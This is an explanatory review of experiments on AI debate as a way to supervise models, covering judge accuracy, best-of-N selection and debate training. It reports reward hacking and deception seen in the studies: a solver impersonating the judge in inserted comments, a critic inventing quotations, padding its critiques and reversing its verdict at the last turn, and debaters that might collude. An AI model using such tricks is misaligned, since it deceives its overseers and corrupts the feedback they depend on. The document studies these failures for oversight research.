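Panels of AI judges were less useful. Increasing a panel from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven brought no clear improvement, and requiring three copies to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. The copies tended to give in to the majority. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, a judge that disagreed with the other two gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this result could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak, though, because the judges were defending beliefs from their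 instructions and had no reason to expose a liar.

Panels that mixed different models did better. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, and judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers also gave the judges on mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so the benefit could have come from those rather than the variety of models.

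### Errors in the answer key

A good debate can look like a bad one if the answer key is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes an earlier experiment where this happened, using a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench. Judges who heard a debate appeared to accept 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the tests that decided which solutions were correct. One task was to list a series of dates, counting both the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten, the judge agreed with them, and the test marked all three wrong. The researchers reviewed the whole set with the help of AI and flagged at least one problem in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

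A debate about mathematics can reach the right answer through incomplete reasoning. In one trial debate, the critic accepted a crucial step without proof, and the final number happened to be right. Scoring only the number would count this debate as a success, so the researchers left mathematics out of the paper and suggested grading the reasoning as well.

These are tasks on which people thought they had reliable answers. Judging whether a research plan is sound would be harder still to score.

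### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate lying from being wrong. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, repeating and rewording each question to find out what the models believed, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, arguing both for and against their own opinions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

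All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, so it probably already favored one side. Companies train chatbots on similar material and for similar values, so the judge may often have favored the side the debaters believed. A model arguing for its own belief would then have an advantage even if it could argue equally well for the other side.

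Another part of the experiment makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments, one for and one against a belief held by the model that wrote both, without saying which was which. GPT-5 generally rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to contain more evidence. If arguing against one's beliefs were just harder, these arguments should have been worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people. However, GPT-5's own opinions may have affected its ratings, and the arguments it rated higher wouldn't necessarily win a debate.

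When the researchers described a judge who would disagree with a model's opinion and let the model choose which side to defend, it often chose the judge's side. This is a problem for the 2018 design, in which debaters choose their own answers, because they may choose answers that match the judge's expected prejudices.

Since these questions had no correct answers, the experiment could not measure whether the correct side tended to win. Researchers could repeat it with factual questions that a model consistently gets wrong, and have two copies of the model argue opposite sides. If the copy defending the model's mistaken belief won more often, the advantage would come from believing a claim, whether or not it was true. Debate between copies of a model would then tend to reinforce their shared mistakes.

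## What happens to judges as AI debaters get better at winning

The experiments in the last section mostly used AI models without further training. To find out how debaters' skill affects a judge, researchers have to make debaters better at winning and check whether the verdicts become more accurate. They began by comparing weak debaters with strong ones, and have since trained models on a judge's verdicts. The results are mostly encouraging, but a critic trained to win tends to start deceiving the judge unless something prevents it.

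### Skilled people and an early chatbot

In 2023 Michael and colleagues compared human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, with copies of GPT-4. This was the experiment with short stories that the judges, all of them people, had not read. The debaters could show them short passages that the software confirmed were genuine. The judges were right this often:

| | GPT-4 | People |
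|---|---|---|
| Debate | 78% | 84% |
| Consultancy | 80% | 74% |

With more skilled speakers, debate worked better and consultancy worked worse. GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant for the wrong answer, they still got 87% of the questions right, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. It was also a poor debater, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

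This is only weak evidence of a trend. The gap between human debate and human consultancy was probably not due to chance, but the figures for GPT-4 did not differ clearly from either. People and GPT-4 also differ in ways other than debating skill. Michael and colleagues add that there may be strong dishonest tactics that their debaters never found. If so, the judges succeeded partly because the dishonest debaters made mistakes.

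### Picking the most persuasive argument

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the debaters' skill across many levels, using the same kind of story questions. Their main technique was *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes *N* versions of an argument and a second model picks the one it rates most likely to persuade the judge. The second model had no access to the story, so it had no direct way to favour the truth. With 16 versions, there is an 81% chance that at least one is among the best tenth of what the model would write (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

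The researchers made 20 debaters in this and similar ways and held a tournament. Opponents debated each question twice, swapping sides the second time, so that nobody gained from being assigned the easier answer. The researchers used the results to give each debater a chess-style rating.

Each debater also got separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. The difference between the two directly measures the truth advantage, and it was larger for more persuasive debaters. When a debater faced a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a higher overall rating. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge and best-of-16 debaters, accuracy was 76%, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 rating points. The judge alone was right 48% of the time. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate, and accuracy with best-of-16 consultants was 54%.

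So the truth advantage can grow with skill, at least on these questions. Much of the growth may have come from the quotations. Software marked the genuine ones, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and stronger debaters used more of them. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, but it rose when they kept the quotations and removed the arguments. On balance, then, the debaters' own words were helping the wrong side.

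The debaters may also have been unusually bad at lying. Companies had already trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model trained only to win could stop doing this.

Human judges were more accurate than the AI judge, scoring 88% after debates and 78% after consultancy. But they saw only the strongest debaters, so the evidence for the upward trend comes entirely from AI judges.

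### The first trained debaters

Best-of-*N* selection can only choose among arguments that a model already writes. Training is a harder test because it can teach the model arguments it would almost never have produced. Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic reported an attempt at such training in 2023, but it did not make judges significantly more accurate, according to Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

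Arnesen and colleagues had more success with Llama 3 8B, a small model, on the story questions. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. At the end of each version, a judge gave its confidence in the two answers. Training then made the model more likely to write the speech that had led to the better result. The researchers did not use the right answers in training.

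During training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. When copies of the final version debated each other, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with the starting version. The final version also quoted 96% more words from the stories. Consultants trained in a similar way seemed to quote less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Their training did not make the judge more accurate.

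A second judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters in almost the same order as the first, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that the debaters had learned to argue better, while the consultants had partly learned what worked on the first judge specifically.

It is less clear that the improvement came from arguing with an opponent. Earlier in the project, NYU's Alignment Research Group had tested single-turn debates. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, but they improved almost as much in *double consultancy*, where two consultants defend opposite answers and never see each other's arguments. The researchers warned that a rise in accuracy with skill doesn't by itself support debate.

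In the later experiment, debates had two turns, so each side could reply to the other. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after double consultancy and 68% after ordinary consultancy. The judge did just as well with one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, so most of the benefit came from seeing the case for both answers. Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because debaters would refute each other's lies, but the experiment showed little sign of that. However, debate was the only format in which the judge's accuracy clearly improved as the models trained. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that facing an opponent in training discourages models from using tricks, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a supported one.

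The judge in this experiment was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model than the debaters. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read the story. A 4-point rise under these conditions is little evidence of what would happen with debaters that reason better than the judge.

The NYU group also showed that a judge can be easy to exploit. They edited the speeches for the wrong answer to restate the question and that answer at the beginning and end. This raised the error rate of an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge by 10 percentage points. Training the judge on human verdicts removed the effect. But the researchers already knew about this trick, and a debater can keep looking for others during training.

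### Training against a judge that never learns

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind came closer to the situation debate is meant for. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, given different instructions, played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. Bob gained whatever reward Alice lost. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It never changed during training, however often the debaters fooled it.

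The researchers also trained Alice alone against the same judge, and trained another copy directly on the right answers to see how much improvement was possible.

They measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong ones it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *FN* is the number of correct ones it rejects. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct.

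Correlation shows judge hacking more clearly than accuracy does. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones is 85% accurate, with a correlation of 0.58. If Alice learns to make almost everything look right, the judge might accept 74 of the correct solutions and 23 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall only to 76%, but the correlation would drop to 0.17.

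When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while the correlation fell, and her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob as critic, the correlation stayed steady for much longer, and her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between Alice's peak alone and that result.

Two percentage points is a small gain. Its steadiness is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

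When Alice trained alone, she also learned to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When she trained with Bob, Alice did not develop this habit, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step. This fits the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that criticism helps judges who check it.

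The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the comparison rests on only four debate runs with slightly different settings, three runs of Alice alone and one run with the right answers. To keep debate training stable, the researchers also cut the learning rate (how much each update changes the model) to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Some of the delay in judge hacking could therefore be due to slower learning.

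### How the critic tried to win

Bob's behaviour was much less reassuring. His default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because conceding lowered his reward. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Bob also won by writing more. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that Alice's accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a length limit. They capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised Bob for going over, but did not limit his private thinking. All three limits worked, though at 150 words he became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

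Policy debaters who talk very fast exploit a similar weakness, but Bob could add words without adding arguments. Khan and colleagues had also found that AI judges preferred longer arguments even when the longer ones were worse, and had discarded any argument outside a range of about 70 to 150 words.

Some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a judge who finds the subject difficult, and an honest critic who found one would lose under the limit. The limit also applied only to critiques and rebuttals, so Alice could still hide a mistake in a long solution.

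Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob exploited this by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, although she too began to use capital letters and accusations. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

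Another test suggests that a debater can learn to recognise the truth without learning to persuade the judge of it. The researchers gave Bob a separate task, using the right answers to reward him. He learned to say whether a solution was correct fairly well, but improved slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for Bob to learn from.

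### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a very similar way in 2026, with a worse result for the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. In one version, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then denounce it in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply.

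A judge can become less accurate while the answers it rewards get better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bullying critic leads the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. If 70% of the solutions are correct, only 42.5% of the verdicts are right, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a correct solution still wins 20% of the time and a wrong one only 5%, so the solver does best by being correct.

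The DeepMind team cares about whether Alice learns to give correct answers, since they keep only her first answer when they put the model to use. They compare Bob to an attorney who must argue his case whether or not his client is guilty, so he may even lie if that helps train Alice. This is reasonable, but it depends on Bob's lies hurting wrong solutions more than correct ones. If Bob found an accusation that worked equally well against every solution, Alice's reward would no longer depend on whether she was right. The view also offers little to someone who wants to read a debate and decide whether to trust an answer.

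### Whether the critic needs to improve

Debate theory assumes that both sides get better together. In 2026 Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested what each side's improvement contributes. They used best-of-*N* selection as a low-compute substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then scored every possible ending. The researchers could make the critic stronger by selecting the critiques that did the most damage, and the solver stronger by selecting the solutions that held up best. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

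Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made the programming answers less accurate, even as the judge accepted more of them. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the effect on accuracy, and making the critic stronger barely changed accuracy further. Replies helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

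If this holds up, the adversarial training central to the 2018 proposal may be unnecessary, because any competent critic would be enough. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, Alice was no better off with a critic that had not trained alongside her than with no critic.

The two methods might disagree because they put different kinds of pressure on the solver. Best-of-*N* selection starts afresh on every question, so the solver can't carry a trick between questions. In training it can, and Alice's impersonation of the judge was such a trick. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem, in which case tricks would spread faster than skill. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver finds a trick that works against it every time. After that, only a critic that keeps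 learning can respond.

Arcadia Alignment's experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic. The researchers accept this and suggest the benefit may appear only on harder questions or under more pressure.

### Why the results differ

As debaters became more skilled, judges became more accurate in the experiment by Khan and colleagues and slightly more accurate in the one by Arnesen and colleagues. The judge's reliability held fairly steady in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues and fell in the one by Wells and colleagues. In the first two experiments, the debaters had genuine quotations that the judge could trust. In the mathematics experiments, the judge saw the whole problem but had to work out whether a criticism was sound.

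Problem difficulty probably explains part of the difference between the last two. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of its problems before training, and think this is why Wells's team limited how long it could reason. If Alice is right on 95 problems out of 100, Bob has only five real errors to find and spends nearly all his practice attacking correct solutions. If she is right on 70, he has 30 real errors to find and gains much more from learning to find them.

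Speaking order also matters. A critic reads the solution before attacking it, while the solver must prepare for any attack. Giving the critic the last word adds to this advantage. Wells and colleagues' critic used the last word for a late reversal, whereas Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge became more reliable when Alice spoke last.

Length limits may be the most important difference between the two experiments, although nobody has run them with only the limit changed. Kenton and colleagues, who are optimistic about debate, think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. This means that the truth advantage in their experiment depends on a particular set of rules, which they found by trial and error with an answer key to check against.

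More elaborate rules from theory may not remove the need for such trial and error. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Mathematics, people and contested questions

Mathematics is a favourable case for debate. A wrong solution usually contains a definite mistake that a critic can point to, and a judge can often redo a calculation. The judge in the DeepMind experiment could also solve most of the problems alone, unlike a person supervising an AI on research beyond human expertise. But the task was harder than debate needs to be in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A flawed argument can still end in the right number, so after finding a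 mistake, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself.

A contested question, such as whether a research plan is wise, may have no single step that a judge can check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder on such questions to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones.

Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues all had people judge debates, but none of these experiments trained the debaters against human judges. Their results show that people can learn from AI debates, but not what would happen once the debaters had spent thousands of rounds finding out what people fall for. People may well share the AI judges' bias towards longer arguments, since AI persuaders that made more claims moved people's opinions further.

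Training directly on human verdicts would be very slow. Arcadia Alignment's method produces 50,000 endings for a single question when it includes replies, and a person judging one a minute would need more than 800 hours to get through them. Developers could instead train an AI judge to imitate people, as Arnesen and colleagues did, then train debaters against it and show the finished debates to people. A fall in human accuracy would reveal that the debaters had learned tricks that fool people as well as the AI judge.

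The debaters in these experiments also had no long-standing aims of their own. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but rewards in training soon led Alice to ignore the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test. Two models that already shared a hidden goal might cooperate to mislead the judge instead of exposing each other. The DeepMind team therefore wants to begin debate training before models are misaligned enough to cooperate in this way.

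For questions without an answer key, the team suggests training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge, which the debaters never encounter, as a stand-in for the truth. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge. If an argument fooled both judges, the experiment would record a false answer as correct.
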